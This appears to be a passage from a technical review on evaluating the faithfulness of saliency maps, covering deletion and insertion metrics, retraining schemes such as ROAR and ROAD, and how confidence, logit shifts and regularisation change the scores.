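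Picard and colleagues state the second result for added noise, but they appear to have meant subtracted noise, because adding a positive amount to a feature with a positive weight raises the logit. Their main point still holds after this correction. Zeroing a feature tests its whole contribution, while a small shift tests the model's sensitivity to it, so the two tests can give different maps the higher score without either map being wrong.

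A metric can also miss errors in a map when both use the same baseline. Kavak and Wachinger point out that integrated gradients with a black baseline assign zero attribution to black pixels, even when these pixels matter. A deletion test that blacks out pixels can't detect this error, because blacking out a black pixel changes nothing.

The insertion metric looked more stable on ResNet-50, but this was misleading because about 80% of its score came from pictures far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from pictures still close to it. Picard and colleagues measured this as the distance between each altered picture and the nearest training example, as represented inside the network. Insertion starts from a picture made entirely of replacement values, so any map that quickly restores something recognisable scores well. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion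 score, as many researchers do, didn't stabilise the ranking either.

A good replacement should remove information and still leave an image the model can process normally. None of the 11 replacements did both well. Those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data, and with most of them ResNet-50 predicted a class with high confidence even when none of the original image was left.

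Filling the removed region with a generative model can restore the evidence the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and a faithful map marks the snow. When the snow is removed, a generative model would probably fill the gap with more snow, so the prediction would stay the same and the map would score badly despite being faithful.

Picard and colleagues instead generate an image that produces zero activity in the layer just before the model's output, and replace the removed pixels with pixels from that image. This gave a better compromise than the 11 standard choices. However, each model needs its own image, so comparing two differently trained models would also mean comparing two replacement images.

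### Four replacements on a breast MRI classifier

Poolpol and colleagues examined the same problem in medical imaging. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They split the scans by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The classifier was a vision transformer that processes a scan slice by slice. They removed patches in steps of 5% and averaged the area under the confidence curve across the three classes.

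Two of their replacements were fixed values far outside the normal range, ten standard deviations below the mean ("black") and ten above it ("white"). They also tried the lowest brightness in each scan, and attention masking, which stops the transformer from using a patch at all. These are the deletion areas for a random ranking and four of the maps, where lower is better:

| Map | Black | Scan minimum | White | Attention masking |
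|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beat the random ranking by 0.008 and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beat random by 0.176. Poolpol and colleagues think the black patches' extreme values disrupted the model so badly that the choice of patches hardly mattered. Someone who tested only with black patches might have concluded that all the maps were worthless.

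They also report that the order of the two best maps, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, depends on what replaces the removed features. The evidence for this is weaker, because the gaps between the two maps are at most 0.010 and lie well within the confidence intervals.

Comparing a class-specific map with one that is the same for every class can also mislead. Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class, while a map of the transformer's attention does not depend on the class. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion area with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 for attention in the last layer. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from its maps being class-specific. The researchers recommend comparing class-specific maps only with each other.

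### Retraining on reduced inputs

If the trouble is that the model has never seen damaged pictures, one remedy is to train it on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a model and compute a map for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. In each picture, replace the top-ranked share of pixels, say 30%, with the average colour.
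3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the map.
5. Repeat for other shares, and for a random ranking.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" supports retraining with a test on ImageNet. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, but a new network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, so the drop came mainly from the unfamiliar look of the pictures.

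ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets from three image collections and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

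ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one that produced the map, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model recognises cats only by their ears, although whiskers would work equally well. A faithful map ranks the ears first. If we remove the ears from every picture and retrain, the new model learns to use whiskers and accuracy stays high. The map therefore gets a poor score, even though hiding the ears from the original model would have ruined its predictions.

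Hooker and colleagues reply that testing several removal levels would reveal the redundancy, because accuracy should fall sharply once every redundant feature is gone. Even if it does, the test wouldn't show which of those features the original model used. They also advise masking any inputs that the original model ignores, for example because of an L1 penalty, before retraining. Otherwise the new model may start using those inputs, and ROAR would undo the change in reliance that regularisation produced.

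EVAL-X, a related test, also grades maps with a separate model, which is trained on randomly masked inputs. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed that highlights can score well on it without containing any information about how the original model reached its prediction. For each film review, they took only the predicted label from the original model, then highlighted the words most typical of that label in the training data. With ten highlighted words, the EVAL-X model was right 83.7% of the time, close to the original model's 92.5% on whole reviews.

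### Filling the gaps without revealing the mask

Retraining creates another problem, because the new model can learn from the shape and position of the removed area. For example, suppose the label is whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the removed pixels are on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained model can predict the label from the position of the removed pixels, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a poor score.

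Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this leak can be very large. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, giving it only the masks and no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures.

ROAD ("remove and debias") makes the removed pixels hard to spot. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a model can't detect the averaging.

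When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour and the model was retrained, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight kinds of map, with a rank correlation of −0.01. ROAD's method of filling in removed pixels raised this to 0.61. It also made the rankings with and without retraining similar, with a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for a fixed colour. ROAD therefore skips retraining and tests the original model. It took 33 seconds to evaluate one kind of map, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

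The change also casts doubt on some of ROAR's results. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues removed the most important pixels, filled the gaps with a fixed colour and retrained. Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad averaging came last of four related methods in this test, but first when they used ROAD's filling instead. The replacement colour may explain much of Hooker and colleagues' finding that SmoothGrad is no better than random.

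ROAD's two removal orders still give somewhat different results, though Rong and colleagues note that a map may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than important ones. The method also depends on neighbouring pixels being similar, which isn't true of neighbouring words. If a map's top pixels are scattered, averaging their neighbours may restore much of what the test was supposed to remove.

### Comparing the top-ranked and bottom-ranked features

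ROAR checks what happens without the top-ranked pixels, but not whether they are more useful than the bottom-ranked ones. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compare the two directly. Their metric, DiffROAR, uses two altered copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top-ranked $k$% of each picture's pixels and the other keeps only the bottom-ranked $k$%, with everything else set to zero. They train a new model on each copy and subtract the test accuracies:

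$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k\%\text{ kept}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\%\text{ kept})$$

A random ranking scores zero on average, so the sign of a score is easy to interpret. The method still takes a lot of compute, because it needs two new models for every value of $k$ and the whole procedure is repeated five times. The zeros can also reveal the mask, and the two leaks may not cancel out.

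Shah and colleagues applied DiffROAR to gradient maps. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever they kept less than 40% of the pixels, meaning that new models learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. The score was positive for adversarially trained models.

A negative score alone doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, since the original model may have relied on pixels that are of little use to a newly trained one. Shah and colleagues therefore tested the original model directly, using pictures with a handwritten digit in one half and a meaningless pattern in the other, placed at random. Blanking the pattern changed almost none of the model's predictions, yet the gradient maps of ordinary models highlighted both halves, so those maps were clearly unfaithful.

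### How training changes the response to missing features

Two models can make the same predictions on every whole test image but respond quite differently to images with covered patches, so regularisation can change a faithfulness score without changing accuracy. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a random half of the patches blacked out, it kept its predictions through the removal of many more patches than a ResNet-50 trained on whole images.

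Hsia and colleagues wanted to raise a model's comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence when the highlighted words are removed, without changing its predictions or its highlights on ordinary text. They trained a second model to recognise whether a text was intact, contained only the highlighted words, or had lost them. The system passed intact texts to the original model. It gave the original prediction a probability of 0 if the highlighted words were missing and 1 if only those words were present.

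On film reviews, the F1 score (a measure of predictive performance) stayed at 92.4, while comprehensiveness rose for every kind of highlight:

| Highlights from | Original model | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random highlights on the altered model scored better than any method on the original model. The ranking of the three real methods also reversed. Sufficiency, which is measured on the text with only the highlighted words kept, improved much less, by 0.05 on average, because the original model was already confident on such texts.

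Ordinary regularisation contains no such detector, so these figures can't be used to predict the size of its effect. They do show that a model that performs well on intact texts can get almost any score. The new scores are correct in a narrow sense, since the altered system does change its prediction when those words are removed, but it does so because it detects the removal.

In a more realistic case, Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every text to the training data. Each copy had the same label as the original and kept between 5% and 50% of its words, chosen at random. This resembles the regularisation methods that train on damaged inputs, though their aim was to make the masked texts familiar to the model. Test accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Comprehensiveness changed far more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points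 for highlights found by random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the best.

Not every score fell. For integrated gradients on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, comprehensiveness rose from 34.0 to 43.2, so no single correction would make the old and new scores comparable. Because the researchers recomputed the highlights for the new models, the experiment also doesn't show how much of each change came from the model's response to missing words and how much from a change in the words it relied on.

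Hase and colleagues suggest that scores are often better on ordinary models because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of words whose removal reduces the model's confidence to 0. They warn against preferring such models as "more easily explained", since the advantage comes from behaviour the models were not trained to produce.

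## Where accuracy enters a faithfulness score

Researchers can compute test accuracy and a faithfulness score from the same model and test set, but the two calculations have little in common. Accuracy counts correct top labels on intact inputs. TI sums the probability of one class as it removes more and more points from the input. If it removes 100 points, the intact input supplies only one of the 101 terms, and that term is the class probability rather than the top label used for accuracy.

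TS has more in common with accuracy than the deletion area does, because the probability on the intact input is half of its formula. The deletion area starts after the first removal, so it leaves out the intact input.

If researchers choose the true label as the target class, the model's mistakes also affect the score. Suppose a model gives the true class of a recording a probability of only 0.2 and predicts another class. The TI curve then starts at 0.2 instead of, say, 0.9, and TS can't exceed 0.2 for any map. Mistakes therefore tend to improve TI and worsen TS.

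### The same predictions at a different temperature

Dividing all of a model's logits by the same positive number, the temperature, changes its confidence but not its predicted labels. Suppose a model has two classes, and the logit is the target class's lead over the other class. Removing the map's top-ranked point lowers this logit from 4 to 1, and removing the next lowers it to 0. A temperature of 2 halves all three values.

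| Points removed | Original probability | Probability with halved logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Total drop | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The predicted label, the gradient map's ranking and the accuracy are the same for both models. But the mean has fallen, which improves TI (the negative of this mean, up to a constant factor), and the drop measured by TS has shrunk, which worsens TS. The change in training therefore appears to make the maps more faithful according to TI and less faithful according to TS.

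With two classes, the probability at temperature $T$ is $1/(1+e^{-S/T})$, where $S$ is the logit. Raising $T$ moves every probability towards 0.5. Lower confidence therefore improves the TI score as long as the target class's probability stays above 0.5 for most of the removals. If most of the curve lies below 0.5, the effect reverses, which is why doubling the logits improved the deletion area in the earlier cat example. Löffler and colleagues removed only 20% of the input values, so many of their curves probably stayed above 0.5.

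TS penalises low confidence whenever the removal brings the class down to even odds or below, but it can penalise high confidence if the class stays well ahead. For example, a removal that lowers the logit from 4 to 1 reduces the probability by 0.25. If the logits are doubled, the same removal lowers the logit from 8 to 2 and reduces the probability by 0.12, because both probabilities are closer to 1.

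Insertion follows the same kind of curve but counts a large area as good. Where deletion rewards low confidence, insertion rewards high confidence.

### Confidence and scores in trained networks

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, found this pattern in ImageNet classifiers. They applied nine kinds of map to 12 convolutional networks, including five architectures in both an ordinary and an adversarially trained version:

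| Architecture | Accuracy, ordinary | Confidence, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Confidence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 0.79 | 39.8% | 0.41 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 0.78 | 50.9% | 0.49 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.9% | 0.87 | 50.4% | 0.41 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 0.89 | 56.3% | 0.56 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 0.90 | 66.1% | 0.66 |

The adversarially trained networks consistently scored better on deletion and worse on insertion than the ordinary ones. This held on pictures that both versions of an architecture classified correctly, so differences in accuracy on the tested pictures can't explain it. Across the ten networks, the rank correlation between mean confidence and mean deletion area was 0.88. For one picture of a pay phone, the two versions of GoogLeNet had similar heatmaps, yet one scored better on deletion and the other on insertion.

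Confidence may not account for the whole difference, because adversarial training also changes which features a network uses and how it reacts to blanked pixels. The researchers didn't try rescaling the logits until both versions were equally confident, which would have separated these effects. Their advice against using insertion or deletion to compare models whose confidence differs a lot is still sound.

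*Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) changed only the temperature. Temperature scaling is a common way to calibrate a classifier, which means adjusting its confidence to match how often it is right. For map methods that treat the model as a black box, calibration improved the deletion area or left it unchanged. The paper presents this as a gain in faithfulness, but calibration usually lowers confidence, so part of the gain may be the same arithmetic as in the table of halved logits. Arithmetic may not be the full explanation, because the maps also changed and a second measure improved.

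### Controlling for confidence

The simplest control is to choose a temperature for each model, before removing anything from the inputs, so that both models have the same average confidence on intact inputs. In the two-class example, this makes the two curves identical.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that in real models a single temperature works unevenly across the range of confidence and when the data change. Covering a picture with grey squares changes the data a lot, so two models whose confidence matches on whole pictures may still differ on damaged ones. The paper also cites Tropeano and colleagues (2026), who found that pruning, the removal of parts of a trained network, affected faithfulness and calibration independently. Good calibration therefore can't replace a test of the maps.

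Another option is to normalise the curves. Dividing each curve in the example by its starting value gives means of 0.75 and 0.76, which nearly removes the difference. Rescaling both curves to run from 1 to 0 works less well, giving means of 0.49 and 0.44, because temperature also changes a curve's shape. Flip-based metrics avoid the problem entirely.

It might seem easier to record logits and do without the softmax. But logits have a worse problem.

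### Different logits behind the same probabilities

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that two models can give identical probabilities for every input and still have completely different gradient maps. Take any function $g(x)$ of the input and add it to every logit, so that $\tilde S_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x)$ for each class $c$. The softmax cancels it:

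$$\tilde P_c = \frac{e^{S_c+g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c.$$

The gradient of the logit doesn't cancel it:

$$\nabla \tilde S_c = \nabla S_c + \nabla g.$$

Because $g$ is arbitrary, we can set $g = h - S_c$ for any function $h$. The logit of class $c$ then becomes $h$, and the map becomes the gradient of $h$. Accuracy, confidence and training loss do not change.

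For example, suppose the cat logit is 3(ears) + 1(whiskers) and the dog logit is 0. The gradient map for "cat" assigns 3 to the ears and 1 to the whiskers. If we add 10(whiskers) to both logits, the map assigns 3 to the ears and 11 to the whiskers, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the logits, which is still 3(ears) + 1(whiskers).

A deletion test that records the probability reveals the error. Hiding the whiskers lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.95, while hiding the ears lowers it to 0.73. A test that records the cat logit would give the misleading map a good score, because hiding the whiskers lowers that logit by 11 and hiding the ears lowers it by only 3. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that removal tests measure changes in probability or accuracy.

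Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the problem on VGG19, a standard ImageNet network. They summed the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top left corner of the image, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The network's softmax outputs didn't change. Further training wouldn't fix the maps, because the addition doesn't affect the loss.

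When Lerma and Lucas computed Grad-CAM from the probabilities, the maps of the altered network were the same as before. The derivative of a probability with respect to an input or activation $x$ shows why:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\sum_i (\delta_{ic} - P_i)\,\frac{\partial S_i}{\partial x},$$

where $\delta_{ic}$ is 1 if $i = c$ and 0 otherwise. The terms in brackets add up to zero, so anything common to all the logits drops out. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the equivalent result for whole heatmaps. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, its map from the probability of class $c$ is

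$$E_c^{\mathrm{post}} = P_c\sum_{k\neq c} P_k\,\big(E_c^{\mathrm{pre}} - E_k^{\mathrm{pre}}\big),$$

where $E^{\mathrm{pre}}$ are the maps from the logits. The result shows where the evidence for class $c$ exceeds the evidence for its rivals.

Probabilities have a drawback too, because their gradients almost disappear for very confident predictions. With two classes, the gradient contains the factor $P_c(1-P_c)$, which is about 0.02 at a confidence of 0.98 and 0.0001 at 0.9999. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities, but for this reason they allow that Grad-CAM may do better with logits. They also suggest using the logarithm of the probability, though it seldom made a visible difference in their early tests. Taking the logarithm removes only the factor $P_c$, so the gradient still disappears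 as confidence approaches 1.

The heatmap formula also implies that, with three or more classes, confidence affects the map as well as the metric. The formula weights each rival's map by that rival's probability, which changes with temperature. One alternative is to subtract a single rival's logit map, unweighted. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) does this to explain why a model scores one class higher than another, and the subtraction removes whatever the logits have in common.

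Even maps based on the loss or on probabilities can change a lot when the loss barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret add a rapid ripple $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss, which changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but can change each derivative by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the derivative can change by up to 10 while the loss changes by at most 0.001. A smoother model limits how much the derivatives can change in this way.

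### Whether ordinary training causes such shifts

The usual cross-entropy loss does nothing to prevent small shifts common to every logit, though adding the corner of a picture to them all would have to be deliberate. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) found that changing how the last layer is trained had large effects. They froze general-purpose pretrained networks and trained only a new classification layer, once with cross-entropy and once with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class separately and therefore penalises a shift common to all of them.

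They first built two classification layers by hand that gave the same probabilities for every picture. They then arranged pictures of different classes in a grid and measured what share of each map's positive attribution fell in the right cell. The scores were 65.7% for one layer and 11.9% for the other. These scores measure localisation, so the higher one doesn't prove that its map is faithful. But maps that differ so much can't both show what determines the same probabilities.

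Accuracy hardly changed when the layers were trained with binary cross-entropy instead of the usual loss. On three vision transformers it went from 73.2% to 72.8%, from 77.2% to 77.6% and from 76.3% to 75.1%. Localisation rose by 15.7, 11.7 and 4.4 points for one of the map methods. For a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels using DINO, localisation rose from 52% to 92% with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. But Grad-CAM didn't improve consistently on ordinary networks.

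Most predictions were also more stable when the researchers deleted the least important pixels first. That result is harder to attribute to the maps, because a different loss can also change the model's confidence.

Preprocessing can have a similar effect. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a copy for values from −1 to 0 and adjusted its first layer to compensate. Both networks classified 98.3% of the test digits correctly and gave the same outputs for corresponding pictures. Their plain gradient maps were identical, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different maps. Zero means black for the first network and white for its copy, so the two maps compare the digit with different pictures. A deletion test that sets pixels to zero would have the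 same problem, because it would turn them black for one network and white for the other.

### Four routes from training to a score

Training can change a faithfulness score through the model's confidence, its reliance, its behaviour on perturbed inputs, or how well the map tracks the model. One point on a deletion curve contains all four:

$$P_c\big(x^{(k)}\big) = \mathrm{softmax}_c\big(S(x^{(k)})/T\big).$$

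The temperature $T$ represents confidence. The model's reliance is how its logits $S$ depend on the features of ordinary inputs, and its behaviour on perturbed inputs is the values of $S$ when large parts of the input are missing. The saliency map affects only which features are missing from $x^{(k)}$.

Reliance can change a score even when the map is perfect. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, compare two linear models with four features, each equal to 1:

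$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

Both models output 1.0, and because they are linear, each feature's exact contribution is its weight times its value. Removing the features in the correct order and averaging the drops gives 0.75 for $f_1$ and 0.90 for $f_2$. The second model scores higher because it depends mostly on one feature. A regulariser that spreads reliance more evenly would lower this score without making the map worse.

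The score also depends on how the model combines features. If either of two features is enough for the model, removing one doesn't change its output, but if the model needs both, removing one does. In Edin and colleagues' example, the best possible score is 0.6 for a model that needs only one feature and 0.925 for a model that needs both.

Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores that any order of removal could reach for that model and input, and to report where the map's score falls between them:

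$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

AOPC is the average drop over all the removal steps. Both linear models now score 1. Both versions of the temperature example also score 1, because the map has the best removal order at either temperature. The score of a map with a mediocre order can still change slightly with temperature.

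Edin and colleagues applied this normalisation to 12 language models and eight kinds of map. On Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between the original and normalised sufficiency scores was 0.97 when ranking maps but only 0.47 when ranking models. Normalisation changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of maps in nine of the ten combinations of five datasets and two metrics. They recommend normalising even when comparing models that differ only in their random starting weights. Trying every order of removing tokens (words or pieces of words) is impossible for long texts, so they use an approximate search, which took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens.

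Normalisation doesn't remove the effect of perturbed inputs, because the search for the best and worst orders uses the same masked texts. To address this, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) splits faithfulness into two conditions. Agreement means the map's scores predict what happens when someone alters the input. Validity means training covered such alterations, for instance by including masked texts. A map could predict a model's response to masking very well and still fail validity if the model was trained without masked texts.

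If a change in training moves the curve for a random ranking as much as the map's curve, the model's general resistance to missing features has probably changed.

The logit shift is the clearest case of a change in how well the map tracks the model. Adding $g$ to every logit leaves the probabilities the same on every input, intact or perturbed, so the model's confidence, its reliance on input features and its behaviour on perturbed inputs can't have changed. If a gradient map then scores worse on a test that records probabilities, the drop must come from a change in the map.

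### How directly faithfulness depends on accuracy

Löffler and colleagues say that faithfulness depends directly on accuracy, whereas their other metrics, such as a map's stability under noise, relate to it "only indirectly". In their experiments with dropout and weight penalties, lower accuracy tended to come with a worse TI, but higher accuracy didn't consistently come with a higher one. They suggest that removing a fixed 20% of the values may hide the connection, and that weight penalties may leave a model with fewer and less predictive features.

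Faithfulness, too, is linked to accuracy only indirectly. If every label in the test set were replaced with a random one, accuracy would fall to chance, but the model, its maps and its TI and TS scores for the predicted class would not change. In the temperature example, the scores change while accuracy stays the same.

Accuracy and faithfulness scores can still move together, because training changes the model in ways that affect both. A model that has learned nothing may give nearly the same output whatever we remove from the input, so every map gets about the same score. A better model may use stronger features, so removing them changes its output more.

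Scoring random saliency maps helps show how much of a score comes from the map. In one of Löffler and colleagues' comparisons, random maps reached a TI of 0.57. This was evidently on a rescaled version of the metric, since their formula can't give a positive number. They take the random maps' score as a warning that TI isn't entirely reliable and advise comparing scores with a random baseline.

### Accuracy and attribution quality across architectures

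Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, found that more accurate architectures tended to have worse maps on ImageNet. They divided each image into 16 patches, deleted one at a time and recorded how far the target class's logit fell. Their score, IDSDS, is the rank correlation between these drops and the map's total for each patch. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the ranks, so a difference in temperature alone can't affect the score.

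Before the test, each model was trained further on pictures, half of which had one random patch missing. This made deleted patches familiar to the models and barely affected accuracy, which rose from 76.1% to 76.9% for ResNet-50.

Maps scored higher on VGG-16 (72.1% accuracy) than on ResNet-50, and lowest on a vision transformer (82.7% accuracy). Making ResNets deeper or wider raised accuracy and generally lowered the scores. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, improved the maps and lowered accuracy by less than two points. BagNet-33, a network built to judge small parts of a picture separately, had an accuracy of only 68.4% but a score of 0.797, compared with 0.25 for the best general-purpose map on ResNet-50.

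This tendency doesn't always hold. B-cos, a version of ResNet-50 designed to be easier to explain, had much better maps than the ordinary version and was only about one point less accurate. BagNet-33 also suits a test that deletes one patch at a time. In a model that combines evidence from many patches, each deletion may change little, and a map can't easily rank effects that are nearly equal. The comparison may therefore partly measure how much each model relies on single patches.

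Another weakness is that IDSDS records logits, so a shift common to all of them could change the drops. Using logits also affects one of the study's side results, that maps computed after the softmax score worse than maps computed before it. The test grades both against changes in the logit, which gives the pre-softmax maps an advantage. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that maps of the Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities, while methods like integrated gradients did better with logits.

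In Nourelahi and colleagues' comparison, the relation between accuracy and map quality depended on the metric. Insertion scores rose strongly with accuracy, as we'd expect if insertion mostly reflects confidence, because the more accurate networks were also more confident. Localisation scores didn't rise with accuracy. AlexNet, the least accurate architecture, was the best on deletion and the worst on both localisation metrics.

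*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.80 between factual accuracy and one measure of attribution quality. The correlation is based on only three language models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1), all now old. With three points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least that strong about 40% of the time. The paper also describes attributions as better when they favour semantically relevant words, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

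Comparisons across architectures change many things at once, but Srinivas and Fleuret kept the architecture fixed and trained an 18-layer ResNet in four ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 78.0%, and a penalty on large input gradients gave 76.6%. Score-matching, which trains the logits to reflect how typical a picture is of its class, gave 72.2%, and a penalty with the opposite aim to score-matching gave 74.9%.

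One experiment measured how much accuracy each model kept after the pixels its gradient maps ranked lowest were removed. The score-matched model and the one with the gradient penalty did best, although both were less accurate than the ordinary model. The model with the opposite penalty did worst, despite being more accurate than the score-matched one.

Because the better models might just be less affected by missing pixels, the researchers also tested all four sets of maps on the ordinary model. The order was similar, so the maps themselves must have differed. But this version tests how well one model's maps explain another model. The score-matched model's maps explained the ordinary model better than the ordinary model's own maps did. This is good evidence that they marked useful pixels, but it doesn't establish that they were faithful to the model they came from.

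## Weight penalties and dropout

Weight penalties and dropout can change which features a model relies on while its predictions stay the same. This is easiest to see when an input contains the same information twice. Take a linear model with two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and a half-strength copy, $x_2 = 0.5$. Suppose the target class needs a logit of 4, with the other class fixed at 0. The weights then have to satisfy

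$$w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 = 4.$$

Infinitely many pairs of weights do this, and the regulariser decides between them.

The L1 penalty is 4 for the weights (4, 0) and 8 for using only the copy, which would take a weight of 8. Any mixture has a penalty in between, so minimising the L1 penalty gives (4, 0), with no weight on the copy. The L2 penalty, which squares the weights, is 16 for (4, 0) and is smallest at (3.2, 1.6), where it is 12.8.

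Both models give the target class a probability of 0.98. Multiplying each weight by its input gives a perfect map for both, with values of 4 and 0 for the L1 model and 3.2 and 0.8 for the L2 model. Deleting $x_1$ lowers the L1 model's probability to 0.50, and deleting $x_2$ as well leaves it there, so the mean over the three steps is 0.66. The L2 model's probability falls to 0.69 and then to 0.50, for a mean of 0.72. A lower mean is a better deletion score, so the L2 model scores worse because it still uses $x_2$ after $x_1$ is deleted.

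### How dropout spreads reliance

Suppose dropout hides each input half the time during training and doubles the inputs that remain, so that the average logit stays the same. A model that uses only $x_1$ has no usable input in half of the training steps, while a model that uses both inputs has none in a quarter of them. The average training loss is 0.35 for the L1 model's weights, 0.22 for the L2 model's, and 0.18 for the weights (2, 4), with which each input contributes 2 to the logit. Among all pairs of weights that give a logit of 4, (2, 4) has the lowest loss.

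*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) explains why dropout goes further than L2 here. For linear models of this kind, dropout is approximately an L2 penalty on rescaled features. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, give the approximation, which for a single input has the form

$$\frac{q}{2(1-q)}\;c(S)\sum_i (w_i x_i)^2,$$

where $q$ is the share of inputs dropped and $c(S)$ depends only on the total logit $S$. Ordinary L2 squares the weights, so a half-strength copy is at a disadvantage because it needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Dropout squares the contributions, so the copy costs no more to use than the original.

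The three models make the same prediction and all have perfect maps, but their scores differ a lot. The last two columns give the drop in probability that TS would record, which depends on whether the removed stretch contains one copy or both:

| Regulariser | Contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Mean probability during deletion | TS, copies far apart | TS, copies adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4 and 0 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
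| L2 | 3.2 and 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Dropout | 2 and 2 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

Dropout doesn't always spread a model's reliance across features. Helmbold and Long prove that its penalty on a single weight never exceeds about 0.69, however large the weight gets, while the penalty on two weights usually grows without limit as both increase. This growth comes from inputs on which the two features push the prediction in opposite directions, because dropping one feature means it no longer offsets the other. Dropout can then favour a single large weight, even more strongly than L1 does. This doesn't happen in the example, because copies of a feature always push the prediction in the same direction.

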